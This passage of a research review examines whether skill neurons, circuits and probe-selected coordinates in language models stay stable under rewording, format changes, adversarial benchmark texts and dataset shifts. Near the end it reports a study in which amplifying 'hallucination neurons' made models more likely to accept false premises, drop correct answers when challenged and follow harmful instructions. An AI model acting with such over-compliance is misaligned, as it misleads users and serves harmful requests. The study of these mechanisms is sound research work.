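Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured the disagreement that the filter removes. They searched for the neurons behind ParaRel facts in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, treating each wording separately. For each fact, they calculated a consistency score:

CS = (neurons selected under at least two wordings) / (neurons selected under any wording)

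In the invented example, A, B and F recur among eight neurons, which gives 3/8, or 0.38. The real scores were far lower. In LLaMA3-8B, with a search like that of Dai and colleagues, 84% of the facts fell into an "inconsistent" group with an average score of 0.03, and the remaining "consistent" facts averaged 0.16. Across both groups, the average was about 0.05 for LLaMA3-8B, compared with 0.11 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.13 for GPT-2. Three related search methods all placed the same 77% of LLaMA3-8B's facts in the inconsistent group, so the result doesn't depend on one method.

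A low consistency score can exaggerate the change, because tiny differences in the neurons' own scores can decide which ones are selected. Chen and colleagues therefore also set the weights of the neurons found with one wording to zero and checked whether the model had lost the fact under that wording and under others. The table gives their scores for LLaMA3-8B. Higher scores mean more successful erasure.

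| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings together | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Chosen for high, steady scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasure worked about as well on the original wording as it did for consistent facts, but it hardly affected the other wordings. Causal transfer therefore failed for most facts in this model. Erasing the neurons from all the wordings together did affect the other wordings, but it also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, so some of the effect on those wordings is probably due to general damage.

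The last row shows that the instability comes partly from how researchers search for the neurons. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by their average score across the wordings, minus a penalty for variation. Erasing the top neurons affected the other wordings almost as much as the original one and did little damage to the model's general ability. So even facts that seem to have different neurons under each wording have some neurons that matter under several. However, Chen and colleagues tested the neurons on the same wordings they had used to select them, so the result needs confirmation on new wordings.

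These experiments give direct evidence about how rewording affects neurons, but only for facts, not skills. Skill neurons may be more stable, because the search for them combines thousands of reviews, while the search for a fact's neurons uses one sentence at a time. To find out, a researcher could select skill neurons under one written instruction and test the same neurons under another. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues did this.

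### Rewording beyond single neurons

Several studies from 2026 reworded whole instructions but examined parts of the model other than individual neurons. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* studied models that rate text from 1 to 5. Its circuits consist of connections between feed-forward layers and attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. Each feed-forward layer counts as a single component, so a circuit could stay the same even if the model used different neurons within that layer after a rewording.

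The milder test replaced a question about how acceptable a sentence is with a request to rate its acceptability. The stronger test also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", and rephrased the question further. The table gives the percentage overlap between the 100 strongest connections before and after each change. The column comparing two halves of the data shows how much the circuit varies when the prompt stays the same.

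| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

The paper concludes that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This is true on average, with 62% overlap after rewording and 65% between two halves of the data. For judging the similarity of two sentences, however, the overlap after rewording is 16 to 18 points lower than between halves. In two rows it is higher than between halves, which is possible because the reworded prompts can contain the same sentences, while the two halves contain different ones.

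Renaming the labels brings a further drop of 10 to 25 points according to the paper's summary, and up to 28 in the table. Labels seem to matter more than the wording of the instruction, although the extra rephrasing may account for part of the drop.

A rewording can also change what a component does. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-3B how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Under the original instruction, the model answers 14, and the feed-forward part of layer 26 of 28 writes this answer. Replacing that part's output with its average from another counting task changed the answer to 11, so it contributes to the error.

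Venkatesh then tried four other phrasings. He tracked the answer through the model by applying the final output step to the hidden state before and after layer 26 and noting the most likely number.

| Phrasing | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

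Layer 26 replaces the right answer with a wrong one only under the original phrasing. Under three of the other phrasings, the most likely number before the layer is different. Under the "how many" phrasing, it is the same number, 10, but the layer doesn't change it. The layer's weights are the same in both cases, so the hidden states entering it must differ in something other than which number is most likely.

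The model gets three of the five prompts wrong but answers 14 only under the original wording, although Venkatesh writes that the error survives most rewordings. The comparison covers one model and five prompts, and Venkatesh tested the effect of removing the layer's output only under the original wording. It is therefore an example of how a component's role can depend on wording, but it doesn't show how common this is.

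The largest drop comes from a study of a direction, a weighted combination of all the coordinates of a hidden state. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A probe could tell the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.9997), but on reworded versions of 106 other questions, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59.

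The drop is weak evidence about rewording, even for directions, because the comparison lacks a score for the same 106 questions in their original wording. Some other difference between the two tests could have caused it. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the exact wording of the questions, but probes trained on the same questions scored 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions from another dataset, MMLU, whose wording is very different. Replacing individual words also lowered scores about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, so the amount of rewording made almost no difference.

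### Changes of format

In the counting task, changing the format had a more consistent effect than changing the words. When Venkatesh separated the repeated words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces, Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly every time. Layer 26, which had pushed the model towards 14, now pushed it towards 10. None of these separators corrected the answer in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

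Changing the answer format can also change which attention heads a model uses. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the heads that Gemma-3-12B uses to rate a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5 with those it uses to give a yes-or-no verdict. Of 17 heads, the model used three for both formats, nine only for the rating and five only for the verdict. For sentence similarity, it used ten of 25 heads for both formats.

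Components that serve both formats don't always have the same effect in each. The researchers recorded the activations of the shared components while a model gave a high rating, then inserted them while it was giving a negative verdict on another text. This turned 66% to 100% of the verdicts positive in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the task, but at most 25% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The experiment with random label words is the main evidence on format for skill neurons. It concerns the ranking of all neurons and doesn't test whether the top neurons still affect the answer when the labels change.

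### Instructions and worked examples

A model can learn what to do from the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" or from examples such as Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the attention heads behind the two methods on 50 simple tasks. They first recorded each head's average output under prompts that worked. Then they inserted this output into a prompt that gave no useful information about the task, such as examples with shuffled answers, and measured

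effect of a head = P(correct answer with the inserted output) − P(correct answer without it)

For each method, they selected the 20 heads with the largest effects. The sets for instructions and examples shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B (Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.11). Two random sets would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is small but larger than expected by chance.

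The heads selected with short and long instructions, by contrast, were nearly the same. This suggests that the method matters more than the wording, but each comparison averaged over the five best instructions for a task, which could have hidden differences between individual wordings.

Davidson and colleagues also tested whether heads selected with one method were useful for the other. They added up the selected heads' average outputs and inserted the sum into the model's hidden state. When both the heads and the outputs came from instructions, this raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Using heads selected with one method and outputs recorded under the other always worked less well than using the same method for both. But unrelated heads did no better than inserting nothing, so the two methods seem to rely partly on the same mechanism.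 Heads selected with instructions were usually more useful under the other method than the reverse.

The closest thing to a causal test of skill neurons across methods is the noise test Wang and colleagues ran on models adapted with adapters or BitFit instead of a soft prompt. But these methods also train the model on the task, so the result doesn't show whether the same neurons matter when an unchanged model follows a written instruction.

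## Do skill neurons hold up on new or adversarial data?

A model in use receives new prompts and also texts unlike those researchers used to choose its skill neurons, such as much longer reviews or reviews altered to cause errors. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) tested both kinds of change in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2024. Their study is the most direct test of whether skill neurons keep their role on new data, because it uses Wang and colleagues' definition and also switches the neurons off.

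### An adversarial test in two models

Ackermann and Ohmer compared RoBERTa-base, the model Wang and colleagues studied, with T5-base. T5 has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The search for skill neurons uses activations at the prompt vectors, which only the encoder has, so it could not detect any skill neurons in the decoder. They used eight datasets covering sentiment, paraphrase, inference and ethical judgement, with five soft prompts per dataset and 100 vectors per prompt.

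RoBERTa and T5 both had skill neurons on ordinary data. RoBERTa's best neurons predicted about as well as the whole model, and the best ones in T5's encoder did as well as T5 or slightly worse. Zeroing the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons lowered accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons.

Three of the datasets have an adversarial version in AdvGLUE, a collection that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial GLUE*. They altered texts in 14 ways, for example by misspelling words, swapping in synonyms or adding irrelevant web addresses. In one favourable film review, changing "bubble" to "bybble" switched a model's prediction from positive to negative. Five people then labelled each text that an automatic attack had produced, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them gave it the original label. This check removed about 90% of the altered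 texts, and a reader should still be able to label the remaining ones correctly.

Ackermann and Ohmer trained soft prompts on the clean texts, then used the same prompts to test both models on the adversarial texts. The table gives accuracy in percent. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

| Clean dataset | Adversarial examples | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, clean | T5, adversarial |
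|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 78 | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 148 | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 148 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

The 98.7% is probably a misprint, because a much larger RoBERTa with all its weights trained on the task reached only 96.0% in tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues.

RoBERTa does worse than guessing on all three adversarial datasets. T5 does better on two of them, but its 59.2% on adversarial QQP is only slightly above the 59.0% that a model would score by always answering "different", since 46 of the 78 question pairs differ in meaning. T5 didn't simply do this, because its average F1 score was 48.2%, and F1 in its usual form would be zero for a model that never finds a matching pair. The clearest evidence that T5 keeps some of its skill is therefore its 60.1% on adversarial QNLI, where the two labels are equally common.

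### Do the same neurons stay predictive?

Ackermann and Ohmer calculated every neuron's predictivity on the adversarial texts. They kept each neuron's threshold at its average activation on the clean texts, but reselected the best prompt vector and direction. They then compared the clean and adversarial rankings within each layer using Spearman's correlation and averaged the results.

For T5, the correlations between neurons' rankings on clean and adversarial text were 0.57 to 0.84. For RoBERTa, they were −0.01 to 0.07, so a neuron's rank on clean text barely predicted its rank on adversarial text.

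Comparing the two rankings doesn't show whether the model uses the highly ranked neurons, so Ackermann and Ohmer ran a cross-suppression test. They ranked neurons on the clean data, set the top ones to zero and measured the model's accuracy on the adversarial data, then did the same with the datasets swapped. In T5, both versions lowered accuracy on QQP and QNLI more than suppressing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy no more than suppressing random ones, and sometimes less.

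For T5, this is evidence of causal transfer, but the comparison with random neurons makes it look stronger than it is. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that only about 3% of the feed-forward activations in T5-base are above zero for a typical input. Setting a random T5 neuron to zero therefore usually changes nothing, and zeroing almost any group of active neurons would do more damage. A fairer control would use random neurons that are active as often as the selected ones.

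RoBERTa already scored below 50% on the adversarial texts, so switching off neurons could show little there. It did well enough on the clean texts for a loss of skill to show, but switching off the neurons chosen on adversarial texts did no special damage. Either RoBERTa uses different neurons for the two kinds of text, or 78 to 148 examples are too few to find the right neurons.

### Does consistency explain robustness?

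Ackermann and Ohmer cautiously suggest that a model may resist attacks better if it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial text. But their results on film reviews (SST-2) show that consistent neuron rankings are not enough to make a model robust. T5's rankings were consistent on all three tasks, with correlations of at least 0.57, yet it scored 45.4% on adversarial SST-2, nearly the same as RoBERTa.

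The comparison also covers only two models, which differ in architecture, size and training as well as in the consistency of their neurons. Any of these differences could explain why T5 did better.

AdvGLUE favours T5. Wang, Xu and colleagues created the automatic attacks by trying to fool BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only the texts that fooled all three. The collection therefore consists largely of texts that disrupt whatever RoBERTa-type models rely on. If that includes RoBERTa's skill neurons, the selection would tend to pick texts on which those neurons fail. Ackermann and Ohmer also think T5 is probably more robust because of how the attacks were created.

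This bias may not be the whole explanation. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested larger models after training all their weights on the tasks. The average AdvGLUE scores were 33.7% for BERT, 41.7% for ELECTRA, 50.2% for RoBERTa, 56.8% for T5, 59.2% for ALBERT and 60.9% for DeBERTa. ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa even though nobody had designed the attacks against ELECTRA. Measuring how consistent the skill neurons are in all six models would test the proposed link much better than comparing two models.

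Ackermann and Ohmer point out a second problem, caused by T5's inactive neurons. A neuron that is zero for every text gives every text the same label, so it ranks in about the same place on clean and adversarial text. Suppose that such neurons fill the bottom half of both rankings in a layer, and that the order within each half is random. Spearman's correlation would still average 0.75, within the range found for T5, even though the order of the active neurons on clean text would not predict their order on adversarial text.

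Li, You and colleagues found that about 93.5% of the neurons in the first layer of T5's encoder are active less than 10% of the time, though none are completely inactive. They measured this on ordinary text, without a trained prompt. To account for inactive neurons, Ackermann and Ohmer rescaled each model's correlations relative to all its other correlations, including those between unrelated tasks. The link between clean and adversarial rankings remained much stronger in T5 than in RoBERTa, so inactive neurons probably inflate T5's correlations without explaining the whole difference.

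Reusing the original thresholds makes RoBERTa's result harder to interpret. If misspellings raise a neuron's activation on every text, the neuron can fall in the ranking even though it still separates positive from negative reviews perfectly. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that activations shifted relative to the thresholds, that neurons became worse at separating the reviews, or both. Telling these apart would require a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, such as AUROC.

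The small samples add noise to the rankings. With 78 examples, one question pair changes a neuron's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, enough to move it past many others if most neurons have similar scores. T5's rankings held up on the same examples, but its inactive neurons may have made them more stable. Ranking RoBERTa's neurons on 78 clean pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from sample size.

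Finally, as with Wang and colleagues' random label words, a correlation over all neurons is weak evidence about the most predictive ones. Ackermann and Ohmer didn't define a fixed set of skill neurons, so they couldn't measure overlap between sets. Their claim that T5's skill neurons remain among the most predictive on adversarial data is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

### Neurons that outscore the model

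Ackermann and Ohmer found that on the adversarial data, almost all neurons had higher predictivity than the model's accuracy. This is odd, because on clean data only a few neurons come close to the model's accuracy. If thousands of neurons encoded the right answer, the model would seem not to be using them.

Skill neurons scored higher than RoBERTa partly because of how predictivity is calculated. It counts the better of a rule and its reverse, so no neuron can score below 50%, and RoBERTa scored 37% to 45%.

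Ackermann and Ohmer checked this by looking at accuracy without the reversal, and the neurons still did better than the model. This is also less surprising than it sounds, because AdvGLUE contains texts that models tend to get wrong. A neuron that plays no part in the wrong decision might be right about half the time by chance, which is better than a model that scores 37%.

Ackermann and Ohmer offer two other explanations for T5's scores of 59% on QQP and 60% on QNLI. The neurons may predict the labels without encoding the skill, in which case they shouldn't match the skill neurons for similar tasks. Or they may encode something useful that the model doesn't use. A third possibility is luck, because choosing the best of 100 prompt vectors on so few examples can raise even a useless neuron's score well above 50%. Given these possibilities, a neuron's high score on a small adversarial dataset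 is weak evidence that it carries the skill.

### Ordinary changes of data

The results are much more encouraging when the data change without an attack. IMDB contains full film reviews, while SST-2 contains single sentences. QQP pairs questions from Quora, while another paraphrase dataset, MRPC, pairs sentences from news articles. Ackermann and Ohmer took the soft prompt for one dataset, used it on another and calculated

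relative accuracy = (accuracy with the other dataset's prompt) / (accuracy with the dataset's own prompt)

For example, if a prompt from IMDB scored 84% on SST-2 and SST-2's own prompt scored 92%, the relative accuracy would be 0.91. Prompts in both models generally transferred well between datasets for the same type of task.

The neuron rankings followed the same pattern in both RoBERTa and T5. They were similar for datasets of the same type and much less similar for datasets of different types. RoBERTa's rankings can therefore stay similar despite changes in subject, length and source, so their collapse on AdvGLUE must come from something specific to that test, such as the attacks, the carried-over thresholds or the number of examples.

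These experiments did not test the strictest form of predictive transfer, which would be to take one neuron and its threshold from short reviews and use them, unchanged, to classify long ones. A prompt that works on two datasets could work through different neurons in each. The rankings show that similar neurons are predictive on both, but each dataset had its own prompts and thresholds. The best evidence for causal transfer on ordinary data is still Wang and colleagues' finding that adding noise to neurons selected on film reviews reduces accuracy on tweets.

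A neuron's layer probably matters too. In RoBERTa-base, *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) found that prompts for different tasks activate many of the same neurons in the lower layers, but more task-specific ones in the upper layers. Ackermann and Ohmer found most of the highly predictive neurons in the upper layers. This is consistent with neurons transferring between sentiment datasets but not from sentiment to inference.

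Results from newer models are mixed when the task changes. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looked in the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for "value neurons", which carry information about how likely the model is to succeed. The sets found on two collections of maths problems and on ARC, a set of science questions, overlapped more than random sets would. This suggests that the selection is somewhat stable across tasks, but comparison with random sets is a weak test. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers built on neurons that predict hallucinations had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they came from but only 0.56 on others.

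Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other, so testing it from task A to task B is not enough to show that it works from B to A. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that researchers can adjust to make a model generalise instead of repeating memorised answers, or the reverse. Adjusting neurons found on addition problems switched the model to generalising in 65.9% of cases on a task that required it to draw inferences from its prompt. Adjusting neurons found on the inference task did so in only 15.4% of cases on addition. For the switch to memorised answers, the rates were 22.8% and 9.3%, respectively. Even the weaker direction beat a random baseline.

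### Neurons that detect AI-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald compare selected sets across data sources in the most detail, although their "neurons" are hidden-state coordinates in BERT. They left BERT unchanged and trained sparse probes to tell human writing from text by six language models. For each of these six models, they repeated the search 15 times and kept the coordinates chosen at least 12 times. This gave six stable sets, each with 45 to 62 of the 9,216 coordinates.

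The Jaccard overlap between the sets for two generators ranged from 0.00 to 0.24 and averaged 0.073. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.003, so the average is about 24 times chance but still low in absolute terms. For example, the sets for GPT-2 and MPT had 60 and 52 coordinates and shared 12, an overlap of 12/100, or 0.12.

Much of the variation is between base and instruction-tuned generators. GPT-2 and MPT are base models, trained only to continue text. The other four are instruction-tuned, which means they were also trained to follow requests.

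| Pair of generators | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Both instruction-tuned (6 pairs) | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| Both base (1 pair) | 0.12 |
| One of each (8 pairs) | 0.00 to 0.05 |

The sets also lie in different parts of BERT. Its final layer holds 30% to 36% of the coordinates for each instruction-tuned generator, compared with 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT. Blicharz and Grunwald treat this difference between instruction-tuned and base models as a working hypothesis, because two base models are too few to generalize from.

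Repeated searches for the same generator had average overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76, but this ceiling is too high because the searches shared at least three quarters of their texts. In a side experiment, Blicharz and Grunwald drew smaller samples of 2,000 texts from a pool of about 10,000, so two samples would share about a fifth of their texts on average. The overlap was 0.46 to 0.62, which is a better estimate of the ceiling. Changing the generator therefore changes the selection much more than drawing new texts does.

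The selection method affects which coordinates are chosen about as much as the generator does. Blicharz and Grunwald selected coordinates for the same generator with a sparse probe and by individual AUROC, and the two sets overlapped by only 0.05 to 0.19, so many different sets can evidently work.

This helps explain why the selected coordinates also worked on text from new model families. Blicharz and Grunwald grouped 11 generators into five families, chose 91 to 125 coordinates using four of them, and tested a probe that used only those coordinates on the fifth. The probe was 76% to 94% accurate, compared with 89% to 99.7% for a probe that used all 9,216 coordinates. But they didn't compare the selected coordinates with random ones. Since the signal is spread widely through BERT, a hundred random coordinates might also do fairly well.

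The interventions also suggest that the signal is widely spread. Replacing the selected coordinates with their averages lowered a full probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators. Copying their values from a machine-written text into a human-written one changed the probe's classification in 1% to 8% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as with random coordinates. Both results measure the probe's output, and BERT itself wasn't performing detection, so they don't show that BERT uses these coordinates for a skill.

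Blicharz and Grunwald also looked for simple cues that the coordinates might track. For five generators, the strongest correlation was with average word length, but its sign varied. They write that a neuron that rises with word length for one generator falls for another. Their correlations don't support this, because the opposite signs belong to different coordinates. Two coordinates recur in the results, and each keeps its sign. One had the strongest correlation for GPT-4 (0.41) and LLaMA (0.44), and the other for Mistral (−0.51) and Cohere (−0.45).

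The texts came from a benchmark that includes 11 kinds of adversarial attack, such as paraphrasing. Blicharz and Grunwald left the attacks out, so it is still unknown whether the coordinates work on disguised machine-written text.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A neuron can also seem to change meaning when the data change. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at the marker that begins every text. They read the sentences that activated each coordinate most.

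The Quora sentences that activated coordinate 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the coordinate seemed to represent historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing interpretation that did not fit the other two.

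To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for individual coordinates, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Random directions did just as well, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets. So a clear pattern in the top sentences isn't evidence that a coordinate has a special role.

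Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each dataset covers a small part of language and occupies its own region of BERT's hidden space, so the top sentences come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, similar sentences are close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. People are also good at seeing patterns, and some annotators found nearly three times as many per set as others.

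They also looked for meanings that hold across datasets. For each coordinate, they sorted a dataset's sentences into five groups by activation, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders meet this test, so it would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs in single datasets, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets at once.

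Most of these links are therefore specific to one dataset. But 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, because an unrelated word would pass all four tests less than once in ten million tries. Some coordinates track the same thing in every dataset, although the words that pass most often are common ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

Skill neurons are partly protected from this illusion because researchers select them using labels for a whole dataset, not a reader's impression of ten sentences. The illusion can still arise when researchers explain what a selected neuron does by reading its extreme examples, which is how Zhao and colleagues found their last-digit shortcut. Their follow-up comparison makes that interpretation more credible, but another set of problems could suggest a different one.

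Later papers have mostly treated the illusion as a warning about method. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites it as a weakness of interpreting neurons through dataset examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) calls the readable neurons artefacts of using one particular dataset. This is slightly overstated, because the coordinates do respond to those sentences in that dataset, and a few links hold in all four datasets. The same paper extends the criticism to sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into features meant to be easier to interpret. In many settings where probes built on these features had seemed to help, they did no better than stronger baselines.

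*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) advises choosing the dataset carefully or confirming an explanation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to do this by studying neurons that promote one specific next word, using prompts from at least two sources. Such neurons should behave more consistently because their effect on the output is tied to a single word. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

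## Could the probe have picked these neurons by accident?

Annotators working with Bolukbasi and colleagues found convincing patterns even in random directions. Selecting neurons by their accuracy on labelled examples avoids that mistake but allows others. A neuron can score highest by luck because the search tries so many. It can be one of a large group that would have done just as well. It can also carry information about the answer that the model doesn't use.

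### The best of many useless neurons

Suppose that a neuron's activation has nothing to do with sentiment. On n reviews, half of them positive, its rule will be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of

SE = 0.5 / √n

With 872 reviews, the size of the SST-2 test set, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so a single useless neuron will rarely score above 54%. But RoBERTa-base has 36,864 neurons, and predictivity uses either a neuron's rule or its reverse, whichever scores higher. If the neurons are independent, the highest score by chance will be about 57%, or 4.3 standard errors above 50%.

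The table extends this to other sample sizes. The figures were calculated for this report, not taken from the papers. The third column assumes one measurement per neuron, and the last column assumes that a neuron's activations at 100 prompt vectors are independent.

| Examples used for scoring | Standard error (points) | Luckiest of 36,864 useless neurons | Typical useless neuron at its best of 100 vectors |
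|---|---|---|---|
| 13,470 (SST-2 validation) | 0.4 | 52% | 51% |
| 872 (SST-2 test) | 1.7 | 57% | 55% |
| 148 (adversarial SST-2 or QNLI) | 4.1 | 68% | 61% |
| 78 (adversarial QQP) | 5.7 | 74% | 65% |

Luck doesn't explain the accuracy of the original skill neurons, which Wang and colleagues scored on the largest of these samples, but it can still affect which of several good neurons ranks first. At 91.6% accuracy the standard error is 0.24 points, so two neurons half a point apart could swap ranks on a new sample.

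The probe is much more likely to have picked neurons by accident in the adversarial tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues published only the examples built from about a tenth of their original data and kept the rest hidden to protect the benchmark. Ackermann and Ohmer needed the neurons' activations, which the hidden test's submission system doesn't provide, so they had to use the small public part.

Ackermann and Ohmer averaged the best results from five prompts. This brings the neurons' scores closer together but doesn't remove the inflation, because the result from each prompt is already a maximum. If the vectors were independent, a typical useless neuron would score about 65% on QQP and 61% on the other two tasks.

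The vectors are not independent, because they pass through the same layers and draw on the same text. A neuron's activations at different vectors therefore probably rise and fall together. If all 100 vectors gave identical results, they would count as one, and the typical score would be only 54% on QQP and 53% on the others. The real inflation lies between this case and full independence.

This inflation matters for Ackermann and Ohmer's finding that almost all neurons outscored the model on adversarial data. Where the model scored below 50%, as RoBERTa always did and T5 did on SST-2, useless neurons would outscore it even without the inflation. T5 scored 59.2% on QQP, but a typical useless neuron would match that if the 100 vectors behaved like just six independent ones. Matching T5's 60.1% on QNLI would take the equivalent of about 40 independent vectors. The neurons therefore need no hidden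 knowledge to score as high as they did on QQP, and they may not need any on QNLI either.

QQP's uneven labels make a high score even easier to reach. A neuron whose activations all fall on one side of the old threshold gives every pair the same answer, which is enough for a predictivity of 59%. Whole models can do this too. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on GPT-J, Flan-T5 and BLOOM all succeeded on 59.0% of the QQP pairs and 50.0% of the QNLI examples, which are the error rates of a model that always gives the same answer.

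### Why a sparse probe drops one of two twins

A small example shows why a probe with an L1 penalty tends to keep only one of two near-identical neurons. Take two film-review neurons, A and B, whose activations have a correlation of 0.98. In one sample of reviews, A's correlation with sentiment is 0.71 and B's is 0.70. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the probe predicts sentiment with a weighted sum of the two activations, all scaled to have a variance of 1, and that training minimises

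½ × average squared error + λ × (|θ_A| + |θ_B|)

With λ = 0.4 and only A in the probe, the best weight for A is 0.71 − 0.4 = 0.31. B's correlation with what is still unexplained is then 0.70 − 0.98 × 0.31 = 0.396. B gets a nonzero weight only if that correlation exceeds the penalty of 0.4, so its weight stays at zero.

With a few hundred reviews, chance could easily reverse such a small gap in a second sample, giving correlations of 0.70 for A and 0.71 for B. The table compares the results with those of an L2 penalty, which adds ½λ(θ_A² + θ_B²) instead.

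| Sample | L1 weights (A, B) | L2 weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31, 0 | 0.31, 0.28 |
| Second | 0, 0.31 | 0.28, 0.31 |

Under the L1 penalty, the two searches have no neuron in common, although the model hasn't changed and both probes predict equally well. The L2 penalty is higher for one large weight than for two medium ones, so it spreads the weight over both neurons. Cavus and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Zou and Hastie, who proposed combining the two penalties for this reason.

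### The claim about hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues used a probe of this kind to find their hallucination neurons, or "H-Neurons". The probe doesn't read activations directly. It reads each neuron's share of its layer's output at a token:

CETT = length of the neuron's contribution / length of the layer's whole output

A neuron with a high activation but a tiny output vector therefore gets a low value. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name or a date, and averaged CETT separately over those tokens and over the rest of the response. The probe had to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from those of true responses and from all other tokens. This makes the probe less likely to use neurons that respond to any factual statement or to ordinary grammar. The H-Neurons are the neurons with a positive weight in the probe.

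The probe learned only from trivia questions, but it also worked on other collections. It was 63% to 72% accurate on questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open) and 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions (BioASQ). Probes on the same number of random neurons scored 53% to 60% on NQ-Open and 53% to 67% on BioASQ.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise or a misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They also applied the probes to the base models that the chat models were built from. The probes still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance, so Gao and colleagues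 think the neurons form during pre-training, as Wang and colleagues had argued for skill neurons.

Random neurons also performed fairly well, which raises doubts about how special the selected ones are. In Llama-3.3-70B, a random 0.001% of the neurons detected false answers to trivia questions with 68.4% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the H-Neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%, compared with 91.1% for the H-Neurons. Much of the information is evidently available in many different neurons.

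### Five checks on the same claim

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version MedGemma 4B. From each of three collections, they took 2,000 questions, had the model answer each one ten times, and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained an L1 probe on all 348,160 neurons. In Gemma, the probe selected 9 neurons for trivia, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for search-engine questions. Gao and colleagues had found about 35 in the same model.

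They also ran five checks, each of which has a result that should make a researcher doubt that the skill or behaviour is in those particular neurons. The table gives the results for Gemma. For the trivia questions, all the results except those of the switching-off test come from a second run, which selected 10 neurons.

| Check | Warning sign | Trivia | Biomedical | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
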